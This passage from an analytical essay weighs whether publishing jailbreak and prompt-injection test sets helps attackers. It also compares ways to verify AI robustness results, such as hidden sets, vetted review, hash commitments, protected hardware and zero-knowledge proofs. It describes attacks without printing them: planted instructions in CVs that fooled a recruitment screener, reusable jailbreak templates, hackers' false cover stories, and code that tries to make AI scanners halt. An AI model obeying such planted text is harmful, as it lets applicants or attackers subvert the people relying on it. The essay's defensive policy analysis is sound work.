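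Trade secrets are a better objection, but they cover only part of the evidence. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The source code and the company's prompts for the language model could qualify, but the 2% figure couldn't, because the company has to state it in the instructions for use. The test CVs are a less clear case, since they cost money to write and show which weaknesses the company looked for.

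A reasonable compromise would be for the company to publish the number and type of CVs, the definition of success, the number of attempts, the system version and the test date, and to give the authority everything else. That wouldn't let the public reproduce the 2%, but it would expose many bad tests. A reader could see, for example, that the company had tried only one type of attack. If the company also wanted to publish the CVs, it should invent the applicants, because real CVs contain personal data. Whether the planted instructions are safe to publish is a separate question.

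A general benchmark may also fit a particular use badly. An employer might choose the language model at the top of a public prompt-injection ranking even though the test cases involved hotel bookings and emails. Tamponi and colleagues point out that robustness depends on the use, which limits what any general benchmark can prove under Article 15. This is an objection to relying on general benchmarks, public or private, and it doesn't apply to a published test that a company built for its own system.

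A shared test for recruitment systems would avoid much of the problem. Every provider in that market could run it, and employers could compare the results. The test would be useless for medical scanners, so somebody would have to pay for a separate one in each field. The Commission's duty to encourage benchmarks might be a way to get these tests developed.

### Openness in writing the standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards that will affect how providers decide whether 2% is good enough. The public can't see the committee's minutes or a list of its members.

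Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. According to the European Commission, the group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and asked for the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes to be made public. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, and on 27 November 2026 asked the Commission for more transparency about the organisations that write the standards.

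In its reply to the inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and review the finished standards. It had seven officials registered as observers on the committee, and it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it described standard-setting as private and market-driven, and said it had no power to interfere with the technical content if the standards met the legal requirements. In August 2025 it had told the campaign group that the responsible department didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The Commission receives a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have involved small companies and civil society. But without the experts' affiliations, anyone would find it hard to check the claim that a few large companies dominate.

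The committee shares its minutes among participants. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not releasing them more widely. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The court didn't decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes.

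The case for openness is stronger for a standards committee's minutes than for a company's test file. Standards have legal effects for everyone who uses or is assessed by a high-risk system, and minutes are much less likely than a technical file to contain source code. Experts might speak less freely if the minutes named them, but the committee could publish their employers and the reasons for its decisions without attributing each remark. Outsiders could then object to a weak acceptance criterion before companies start to rely on it. However, open minutes wouldn't make it easier to rerun the test behind the recruitment company's 2% figure. A standard that specified what a test log must contain, and required providers to keep the test data for as long as the technical file, would help much more with that.

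## Does publishing attacks and test sets help attackers?

Four of the recruitment company's 200 test CVs reached the shortlist after evaluators planted instructions in them. If the company publishes the CVs, a dishonest applicant could copy one of the four instructions. The company can change its software to block them, but other products built on the same language model may still be vulnerable. Researchers would need the same four CVs to check the company's result, and engineers at a rival firm could use them to look for the weakness in their own product.

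### What evaluators can publish

The risk depends heavily on which parts of a test the evaluators release.

| Material | What an attacker gains | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A guide to which system is easiest to attack | A score doesn't contain an attack |
| Test questions | Usually little | Attackers already know what they want |
| Attack software | A way to make new attacks, including on later models | It takes some skill, and often a lot of computing power |
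| Working attack inputs | Something to copy and paste | The developer may block them |
| Dangerous answers | The harmful information itself | Almost nothing, once people have copied it |

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows which models are cheapest to jailbreak, and a criminal could use it to choose a model as easily as a buyer could. But a criminal can also find the weakest model by trying a few, so hiding the scores would mostly inconvenience buyers.

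Test questions are usually harmless too. A fraudster learns nothing about fraud from reading a request for a fake charity's business plan. Questions from specialised fields, such as chemistry, are an exception when they contain hazardous details. Publishing ordinary questions harms the benchmark more than it helps attackers, because developers can train their models on the published questions.

Attack software stays useful longer than the attacks it produces. A developer can block one string of text from the GCG attack, but the next run will produce a different one. However, the software is harder to use than a ready-made string, and GCG needs a great many queries.

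Working attack inputs take no skill to use, but some are much more useful than others. A string that GCG computed for one request may not help with another. The handwritten template in JailbreakBench worked for most of the harmful requests on the Vicuna model, and anyone can insert a request that isn't on the benchmark's list. One such template may therefore be riskier to publish than thousands of single-purpose prompts.

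Attackers can use a published dangerous answer without an AI model, so improving the model won't stop them. But a second team needs the answers to check the judge's decisions. Chao and colleagues publish the answers they collected, and their default limit of roughly 100 words leaves little room for detailed instructions. A benchmark that collected full-length answers about weapons wouldn't have that safeguard.

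### Repairing hosted and open models

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can update it, or the filters around it, for every user at once. A published jailbreak may then stop working within days if the developer notices it and decides to act.

The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't recall copies already downloaded. A company running an old copy can still add its own defence. When Chao and colleagues added a defence called Erase-and-Check to Vicuna, the handwritten template's success rate fell from 90% to 1% and the random-search attack's from 89% to 24%. They only replayed prompts found by attacking the undefended model, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

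A person who wants to misuse an open model can run it without the defence. They can also retrain their own copy to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak is convenient for them but may not be necessary.

Published prompt injections are a bigger worry for open models, because a business whose agent runs on an old copy remains exposed until it replaces the model or adds a defence that works.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

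In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and critics also drew on that field in their arguments. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that withholding the model was futile.

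Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that both sides were borrowing ideas from a field that might not resemble AI. They proposed a framework for judging whether a publication would help people misuse a technology more than it would help others protect against misuse.

In the framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or sharing it with one another, and on whether they could use what researchers publish. A publication may contain everything an attack requires, or it may be useless without money and expertise. Information about a defence can also help attackers, for example by showing them what a detection system looks for.

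On the defenders' side, it asks:

- whether the defenders already know about the problem
- how many more people will work on a solution after publication
- whether an effective solution exists, or the weakness is part of how the system fundamentally works
- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". How many people fall in this zone depends on what researchers release. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot. Of these, 20 could invent a jailbreak, 100 could apply a method from a research paper, 300 could run attack software, and all 1,000 could paste in a prompt, with each group including the one before it. Publishing the paper would then add 80 capable attackers, the software 280, and the prompt 980. But if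 one of the first 20 has already posted the prompt on a forum that the others read, publishing it again would add no attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe don't think researchers should justify publishing with the common argument that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, since every group could make that excuse. They suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow.

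### Why AI may differ from ordinary software

The framework explains why security researchers usually favour disclosing software flaws, at least after giving the vendor time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own.

Other fields are less fortunate. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

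Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many forms of AI misuse are more like the locks, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise colleagues by their voices, and nobody can patch that habit. Automatic detection may not solve the problem, since attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening phone calls would be costly and intrusive. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security.

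This argument is theoretical, predates modern chatbots, and considers only security. Openness has other benefits, such as faster scientific progress, which could outweigh a loss of security.

The argument about social habits also applies only partly to adversarial attacks, because the flaw is in the AI system and not in the people around it. The developer of a hosted model can respond centrally, which should make publication safer than in the telephone example. But the framework also asks whether a weakness is fundamental, and on that point publication looks riskier, because developers can block particular attacks more easily than they can remove the weakness behind them. Years after researchers began training image classifiers to resist attacks, the leading model on RobustBench still gets about a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures wrong.

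### Two cases: altered images and jailbreak prompts

Suppose researchers publish 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 photographs that they used to test one classifier. These are of little use to someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a website's filter, because that person needs software that can alter their own picture, and such software is already public. The photographs also may not fool a different classifier. Publication helps defenders, because another team can confirm the published score and the developer can rerun the test after an update. The risk is low enough that evaluators should normally publish such a set.

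If a printable sticker made many cars misread road signs, anyone with a printer could use it, and manufacturers would have to update every affected car. Evaluators would have good reason to warn the manufacturers before publishing it.

A repository of jailbreak prompts is riskier than the altered photographs, because using it takes no skill and some prompts work for many requests. Its benefit to defenders depends on whether they can find attacks themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may well discover an attack on their own. For them, the repository is mostly a convenient test. A small firm that builds a product on an open-weight model gains more, since it is less likely to have staff who can invent attacks.

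Publishing attack prompts after warning the developer seems defensible if the model is hosted and the developer responds quickly. The case for publishing is weaker if the developer doesn't respond, or if the prompts hijack agents that businesses run on old copies of an open model.

### The reasons that benchmark designers give

Chao and colleagues note that researchers have often hesitated to release jailbreak prompts because people might misuse them. They sent their own prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing them. They argued that the code for most jailbreak attacks was already public, so malicious users could produce prompts themselves, and that most of the information the prompts elicit was available through search engines. They also argued that developers can train models on the prompts to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks.

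The first reason is strong for people who can run the code but weaker for everyone else, since a finished prompt spares them the work and computation. Some finished prompts were public too. JailbreakBench took its handwritten template from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared such prompts. According to Chao and colleagues, crowd-sourced sites like this have since gone offline, so archiving their contents preserves evidence for researchers but also keeps the prompts available to everyone else.

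The second reason concerns the answers more than the prompts. Even if all 100 answers in the repository are available elsewhere, someone can use one of its templates to ask for information that isn't. The reason is also weaker for HarmBench, whose designers deliberately included some requests that a search engine can't easily answer. HarmBench's attack strings have nevertheless been public since February 2024, shortly after the paper came out.

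The third reason has some experimental support, since HarmBench's designers made a model more resistant by training it on attacks. But they kept updating those attacks, whereas a public repository is a fixed set, and a model trained on it may overfit.

Gray Swan and its partners, by contrast, kept the ART leaderboard private, at least partly to protect the benchmark from overfitting rather than to prevent misuse.

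### Do developers act on published attacks?

Developers use published test material. Chao and colleagues report that within two months of JailbreakBench's first version, Google's Gemini 1.5 team had tested its model with the benchmark's requests, and other researchers had used its prompts and its judge's instructions. This does not show that Google fixed anything as a result.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has patched its models against known attacks. GCG became much less successful on these models after JailbreakBench published its prompts. The handwritten template never worked on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so popular.

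The template's failure is weaker evidence of a patch than it looks, because it also failed on every request to Llama 2, an open-weight model that its developer can't patch after people have downloaded it. Ordinary safety training can evidently be enough to defeat the template. Even if OpenAI did block this well-known prompt, the random-search attack still succeeded on most requests to both models.

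### What malicious users have done with public jailbreaks

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks criminals and state-backed hackers, has published some direct evidence. Its report *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described the jailbreak attempts against Google's Gemini chatbot as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". Google had seen only a "handful" of them, according to Computer Weekly. In one case, a state-backed group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added simple coding instructions. Gemini wrote a routine program to convert data from one format to another, but refused to write it in a different language. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that the public prompts did not get past Gemini's safety controls and that the attackers found no new techniques.

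Hackers do try public jailbreaks, which supports the worry about publication, but they gained little from them, at least in the cases Google noticed.

Later reports describe hackers who write their own cover stories. Google found some of them posing as students or researchers. In the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a Chinese state-backed group told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a new tool, and asked for help testing specific American targets. Another Chinese group triggered the safety systems, and Gemini refused to build what the group wanted. Google closed the accounts involved and used what it learned to improve Gemini and its filters. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives further examples and calls these false roles a simple form of prompt injection, though they would count as jailbreaks under the definitions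 used here.

A cover story like this is easy to invent, so keeping benchmark prompts secret would probably not have stopped these groups. Some attackers don't need one. Google found malicious software that requested pieces of code from Gemini, and the requests looked harmless without their context.

However, criminals do buy access to jailbroken models. The February report describes Xanthorox, an underground service that its sellers advertised as a custom AI for hacking, but that ran on commercial models, including Gemini, that the operators had jailbroken. One person who can adapt a published jailbreak could sell access to hundreds who can't, so counting only the people who read research papers would underestimate the risk.

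Real attackers have also used prompt injection. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), a Japanese article on Google's September report, describes malicious code with a planted message aimed at AI-based security scanners. The message contained extreme text meant to trigger a scanner's safety rules and make it stop analysing the code. The article does not connect the message to a published benchmark.

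All these findings come from Google, which sees little of what happens on other developers' models and nothing of what people do on their own computers. A successful jailbreak may also leave no sign that Google's staff would notice. "Publicly available" prompts don't necessarily come from researchers, since hackers can find plenty on forums.

There seems to be no study of whether releasing a jailbreak benchmark led to more misuse. An AI company could run one by comparing how often the benchmark's prompts, or close variants, appear in its logs before and after the release date. It would then have to separate researchers from malicious users and check how many attempts succeeded. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the logs.

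### The comparison with software exploits

Studies of ordinary software have found both faster patching and more attacks after flaws are disclosed. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that public disclosure of a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly disclosed. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

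Disclosure therefore speeds up repairs and spreads attacks. These studies don't separate the effect of publishing a working exploit from the effect of announcing the flaw. The second study covers flaws that at least one attacker already knew about. The studies can't show whether disclosure increased or reduced total damage.

AI has made the period after a flaw is disclosed more dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, an article on Google's November 2026 report, explains that AI agents can compare a program before and after a security update, identify the flaw the update fixed, write an exploit and test it. Users who haven't installed the update are at risk even if nobody publishes an exploit. Google's chief threat analyst says that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

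Publishing attacks on AI models is like publishing software vulnerabilities in one respect, because it puts pressure on the developer to act. OpenAI probably responded to the public jailbreaks much as a software vendor patches a published flaw.

Publishing a jailbreak is less useful to defenders than publishing a software flaw, because a good software patch removes the flaw, while a fix that blocks one jailbreak may not block a reworded version.

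Fixes can be easier to deliver for AI than for other software. Users of a hosted model get an update without installing anything, and attackers can't compare the old and new versions in detail because they don't have a copy of either. Open-weight models have neither advantage, since users must choose to switch and attackers can study the two versions side by side.

Because of these differences, we can't assume that the factor of two and a half or the factor of 100,000 applies to jailbreaks. The size of either effect for AI models is unknown.

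### When AI systems can write the attacks

Withholding old attacks achieves less if an AI system can produce new ones on demand. Kurakin and colleagues' automated attacker found a working prompt injection in about a third of scenarios even against the most robust model they tested. Anyone who can build or buy such a tool has little need for a public repository. With such tools, many more than 20 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example could find a jailbreak on their own, so publishing one would add fewer attackers.

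Old attacks also seem to lose their value quickly against the best models. By autumn 2026, copying prompts from the 2025–26 competition was a poor way to attack these models, perhaps because the developers had trained on those prompts or improved their models more generally.

On the other hand, AI can help people use published material they wouldn't otherwise have understood. Google's February report describes a Chinese state-backed group that repeatedly gave Gemini the instructions for public hacking tools and asked it to explain them and suggest uses. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, Gemini increased the group's capacity to apply published knowledge. The same help could let more of the 1,000 people run attack software, which would make publishing it riskier.

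Published examples may also make an AI model better at attacking. The May report describes hackers experimenting with a public collection based on more than 85,000 software flaws, which a Chinese website gathered between 2010 and 2016. Somebody had turned the collection into an add-on for Anthropic's Claude. The examples steer the model towards analysing code as an experienced specialist would, so it can notice mistakes it might otherwise overlook. Most of the flaws were at least ten years old, so an attacker looking for one to copy would probably have ignored the collection.

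An AI system could likewise learn from a large archive of jailbreaks which kinds of deception have succeeded and write new versions, even if a developer has blocked every prompt in the archive. Defenders could also use the archive to generate training examples, so this ability doesn't automatically favour attackers. But it weakens the argument that an archive becomes harmless once its prompts stop working.

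Google's evidence is about software flaws and doesn't measure how much the collection improved the hackers' results. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) adds that people were still involved in the attacks and that many of the AI techniques were still being tested. To measure the effect on jailbreaks, researchers could give two copies of an automated attacker the same budget but let only one read an archive of blocked prompts. They could then compare how often each copy succeeds against a model that neither has seen.

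## Can a result be checked without releasing the attacks?

A result can be checked without releasing the attacks, but usually only by some people, and everyone else has to trust them. For example, an inspector could rerun the recruitment company's test in private, but employers and applicants would have to take the inspector's word for the result.

### Full and delayed release

When evaluators release everything, as JailbreakBench does, anyone can replay the attacks, check the judge for mistakes and recalculate the score, so nobody has to trust the evaluators. The drawbacks are misuse and overfitting. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) points out that developers can also tune a model to satisfy a published judge, and cites research showing that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately.

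Evaluators can instead send the attacks to the affected developers, give them time to fix their models, and publish afterwards. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. It works best for hosted models, but once the developer has fixed a hosted model, outsiders can confirm only that the fix works. They have to rely on the model's answers, as saved by the evaluators, for the original score. With an open-weight model, they can still reproduce the original score on an old copy.

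Coordinated disclosure also requires evaluators to reach every affected developer, and one jailbreak may work on models from several companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and many researchers didn't know that some of the systems existed. Eight of the 12 involved some coordination with other organisations, but the paper found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Only two forms included a question about whether the person reporting the flaw had already made it public or was about to.

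The team consulted 49 experts and built a shared form with only six required answers. The form produces a standard report that a researcher can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but nobody has measured whether the form leads to faster repairs.

### A public practice set and a hidden test set

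Evaluators can also publish some of the test questions and hide the rest. Developers can see what kind of test to expect, and outsiders can judge whether the published questions are sensible. Comparing the two scores can also reveal overfitting. If evaluators divide the questions at random and a model fails on 2% of the public ones but 9% of the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public set. Everyone still has to trust the evaluators to run the hidden part honestly.

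MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks, uses this arrangement for its AILuminate safety benchmark. AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, about 12,000 of them in a public practice set. In October 2026 the consortium published version 1.0 of a jailbreak benchmark based on AILuminate.

The jailbreak benchmark uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The evaluators put each request to a model in plain form, then rewrite it using known jailbreak techniques and try again. A group of language models judges the answers. The "resilience gap" is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models:

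| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Resilience gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

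The attacks made the most difference for requests that models nearly always refused in plain form. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those three recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave answers that the judge failed to understand.

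Version 1.0 hides the attacks, but all 264 requests come from AILuminate's public practice set, so a developer could have trained its model to refuse them in plain form. That would improve the model's result on plain requests and could widen its resilience gap, even if the model was no easier to attack. MLCommons plans to take the requests from AILuminate's hidden set in version 1.1.

Secrecy also limits which models the evaluators can test. Testing a hosted model requires sending every attack to its developer's computers, where the developer may be able to read it. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly to keep control of the prompts and partly because the terms of use may prohibit such tests, so the benchmark has no scores for models such as Claude and Gemini.

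### What outsiders can and can't see

MLCommons has become more open about results. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* graded models without naming them, and MLCommons warned that the benchmark's judge made too many mistakes for high-stakes decisions. Version 1.0 names the models and publishes each one's overall grade and resilience gap, along with the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withholds the attack prompts, the code, the models' answers and the judge's exact set-up.

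On a set of 859 answers labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, even if all of them were safe. But it flagged only 18.65% of the answers in the benchmark's attack tests, so the error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. The labelled answers may have been harder to judge, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. An outsider can spot the mismatch from the published figures, but would need the answers and labels to explain it.

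Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise. They also withhold each model's results for particular kinds of harm because they can't yet give a proper margin of error. But child-safety experts told them that such results would help organisations that deal with child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons expects to publish them in later versions.

### Access for vetted reviewers

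MLCommons keeps the full record for auditors and researchers it authorises. A reviewer could use it to check the judge's error rates, recount the successes and look for weak attacks. So far, one of the consortium's member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A member may know the subject well, but it has an interest in the consortium's reputation, so an outsider's review would be more convincing.

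Reviewers can find faults that the public cannot see. Under the benchmark's rules, a model used to create the attacks should not be tested, since the attacks may work unusually well on it. After the test, Maple and colleagues discovered that one attack had used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested. They kept the result, disclosed the problem and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. The list of attacks is secret, so readers know about the overlap only because the team reported it.

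The ART benchmark, built from the 2025 competition, also withholds attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, its designers planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, and to add new attacks from later competitions. They had good reason to be careful with the attacks, because one reusable template that could carry almost any harmful task made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the behaviours tested.

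With only the test cases, outside researchers could check that the scenarios were realistic and try their own attacks, but they couldn't reproduce the original success rates. The British and American AI institutes coordinated the competition's judging, so readers don't have to rely on Gray Swan alone for what counted as a success. However, the British institute also sponsored the competition and helped write the paper.

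Vetted access gives the evaluator power over its critics. The evaluator could turn away a researcher who is likely to find faults, or make reviewers sign agreements that stop them from reporting what they find. It could reduce this risk by publishing the criteria for access and letting reviewers publish their conclusions, but not the attacks.

### Testing by an independent or public body

An independent body can write its own attacks as well as check someone else's. FAR.AI wrote its own for its AI Security Leaderboard, as did CAISI when it attacked Claude on AgentDojo. Employers who rely on a laboratory's test have to trust that the laboratory is competent, puts the same effort into each product, and is independent of the companies whose products it tests.

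A second laboratory could test the same product with its own secret attacks. If both laboratories found that about 2% of attacks succeed, their agreement would be better evidence than a rerun of the first test. If they disagreed, they would need to exchange attacks to find out why, which they could do in private.

The AI Act provides for public laboratories of this kind. Article 84 requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", whose tasks under an EU regulation on market surveillance include testing products for the authorities. The Commission doesn't seem to have publicly announced one, although it may have made a designation that is hard to find.

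Such a laboratory could keep a hidden collection of CVs and use it to test every recruitment system the authorities send. Employers could then compare products, and applicants wouldn't see the planted instructions. The laboratory would need to run the systems on its own computers or replace the CVs regularly, because each test on a company's server could reveal them.

### Mistakes in a hidden test

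Keeping a test private leaves fewer people to find its mistakes. FrontierMath, which tests AI models on advanced mathematics and involves no attackers, shows how serious this can be. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, and the research organisation Epoch AI kept them unpublished. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. The corrected collection has 338 problems.

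Publication might not have exposed the errors much sooner. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so few people would have checked them. Public tests contain mistakes too. Epoch found the errors without releasing the problems, which shows that the owner of a hidden test can audit it thoroughly. But until then, outsiders had little chance of discovering that so much of the test was faulty. They also had to trust that OpenAI's funding didn't affect FrontierMath, which is used to test OpenAI's models.

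After the correction, models' scores rose but their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch's announcements. This is reassuring for a buyer who only wants the best model, but less so for a regulator, who needs to know whether a system reaches a required level. If faulty test cases make every recruitment system look five percentage points more robust, the ranking stays the same but some unsafe systems pass.

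### Publishing a fingerprint before the test

The recruitment company can prove that it didn't change its test after seeing the results, without publishing any CVs. It puts all 200 into one file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function. This produces a short code called a fingerprint, which is 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 function. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same fingerprint. The random number prevents people from guessing the file's contents and checking their guess against the fingerprint.

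The company publishes the fingerprint before the test. Later it gives an inspector the file, including the random number, and the inspector recalculates the fingerprint. If the two fingerprints match, the company hasn't altered the file.

Publishing a fingerprint takes almost no effort, but it doesn't prove that the company ran the test honestly. The company could invent the answers or test a different version of its system. It could also publish fingerprints for ten sets of CVs and later reveal only the set with the best result. A public register would expose that trick if companies had to enter every planned test and report every outcome.

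Fingerprints also allow spot checks. After the test, the company could publish a separate fingerprint for each of the 200 records, with each record containing a CV, the system's answer and the verdict. The inspector then chooses 20 records at random, and the company has to reveal them. If the company falsified 20 of the 200, the chance that the inspector picks at least one is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181) ≈ 89%

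The inspector would still have to recognise the false record, for example by running that CV through the system again. The other 180 CVs stay secret.

### Running the test on protected hardware

A fingerprint can't show which program ran, but some computer chips can. They contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this technology to test a model when its developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test. Their method works as follows:

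1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring code.
2. The protected area starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying the program and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and code.
4. The protected area decrypts everything, runs the test and releases only the overall score.
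5. The chip signs a second statement, which links the score to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the code. A public log stores this statement.

Anyone can check the signed statement without seeing the model or the questions. If the developer also runs the model in a protected area later, each user can receive proof that the answers come from the tested model. This would solve a problem with closed models, which developers can change without outsiders being able to tell.

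Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a small Llama model, using three ordinary benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They compared protected hardware with an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, the kind of hardware that usually runs language models:

| | Protected hardware | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
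| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Protection makes the test 2.2 times as expensive as on the ordinary processor and about 48 times as expensive as on the graphics chip. (The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the difference between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip.)

If the company's test uses 1,000 tokens per CV, or 200,000 in total, it would cost $11.60 and take 30 hours on protected hardware at these rates, compared with 24 cents and 17 minutes on the graphics chip. The company could easily manage that. But an automated attacker that made 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, at 1,000 tokens per attempt, would need about 200 days on one protected machine. The prototype therefore suits small static tests much better than adaptive ones.

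Newer graphics chips have their own protected areas, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five, though they haven't tested this. When they wrote, the protection also didn't extend across several chips, so the largest models wouldn't fit.

The lower accuracy on protected hardware comes mainly from compressing the model to fit the available memory. The method can prove that the compressed model came from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then test the compressed version and sell the full one. This seems risky for robustness, because one version may refuse an attack that the other does not.

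Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Repeating the test on chips from different manufacturers makes a false result less likely, but it gives thieves more chances to steal the model or the questions, since they only need to break one chip. The signed statement doesn't show that the attacks were any good, so the public has to trust the auditor and the regulator for that.

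### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The company could use one to prove that its system shortlisted exactly four of 200 secret CVs.

To do this, the company first publishes fingerprints of the system and the CVs. It then runs the test and converts every step of the calculation into equations. Software produces a proof that the company knows a system and a set of CVs that match the fingerprints, satisfy all the equations and give a result of four. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the system or the CVs, and without trusting a chip manufacturer.

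The main difficulty is the amount of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe zkML, which produces such proofs for machine-learning models, as "orders of magnitude slower". If a proof took even 100 times as long as the 30-hour test on protected hardware, it would take about four months. When a language model acts as judge, the proof has to cover the judge's calculations too.

In the basic version, whoever produces the proof needs both the system and the attacks. This works when a company tests its own product. But if an outside laboratory wrote the attacks, either the company would have to see them or the laboratory would need a copy of the system. Protected hardware works better here because the company can upload its system and the laboratory can upload its attacks without revealing them to each other.

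### Choosing between the options

Besides giving the authority the complete record, the recruitment company could publish a few practice CVs and register a fingerprint before the test. This would cost little. Employers would get better evidence if an independent laboratory also attacked the system with its own CVs. Protected hardware is worth the extra trouble mainly when the developer and the evaluator refuse to show each other their material. Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for most tests of large models.

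| Option | Who can check what | Whom others must trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can rerun the test | For hosted models, the developer not to change the model | Attackers can copy the attacks, and developers can train on them |
| Release after repairs | Developers first, then anyone | The evaluators, for the original score of a repaired model | Old copies of open models stay vulnerable |
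| Practice set and hidden test set | Anyone can check the practice questions | The evaluators, for the hidden part | Few people can find mistakes in the hidden part |
| Vetted access | Approved reviewers can check the full record | The reviewers, and whoever selects them | The evaluators may exclude critics |
| Independent or public body | The body can run its own attacks | The body's skill and independence | It needs staff, money and access to the system |
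| Fingerprint published in advance | Anyone who later receives the test set can check that it is unchanged | The evaluators, to run the test honestly | It proves nothing about the answers or the score |
| Protected hardware | Anyone can check which model, code and questions produced the score | The chip's manufacturer, and the auditor for the quality of the test | It is slow, and large models may not fit |
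| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone can check that the calculation was correct | Whoever chose the attacks, for the quality of the test | It takes far more computation |
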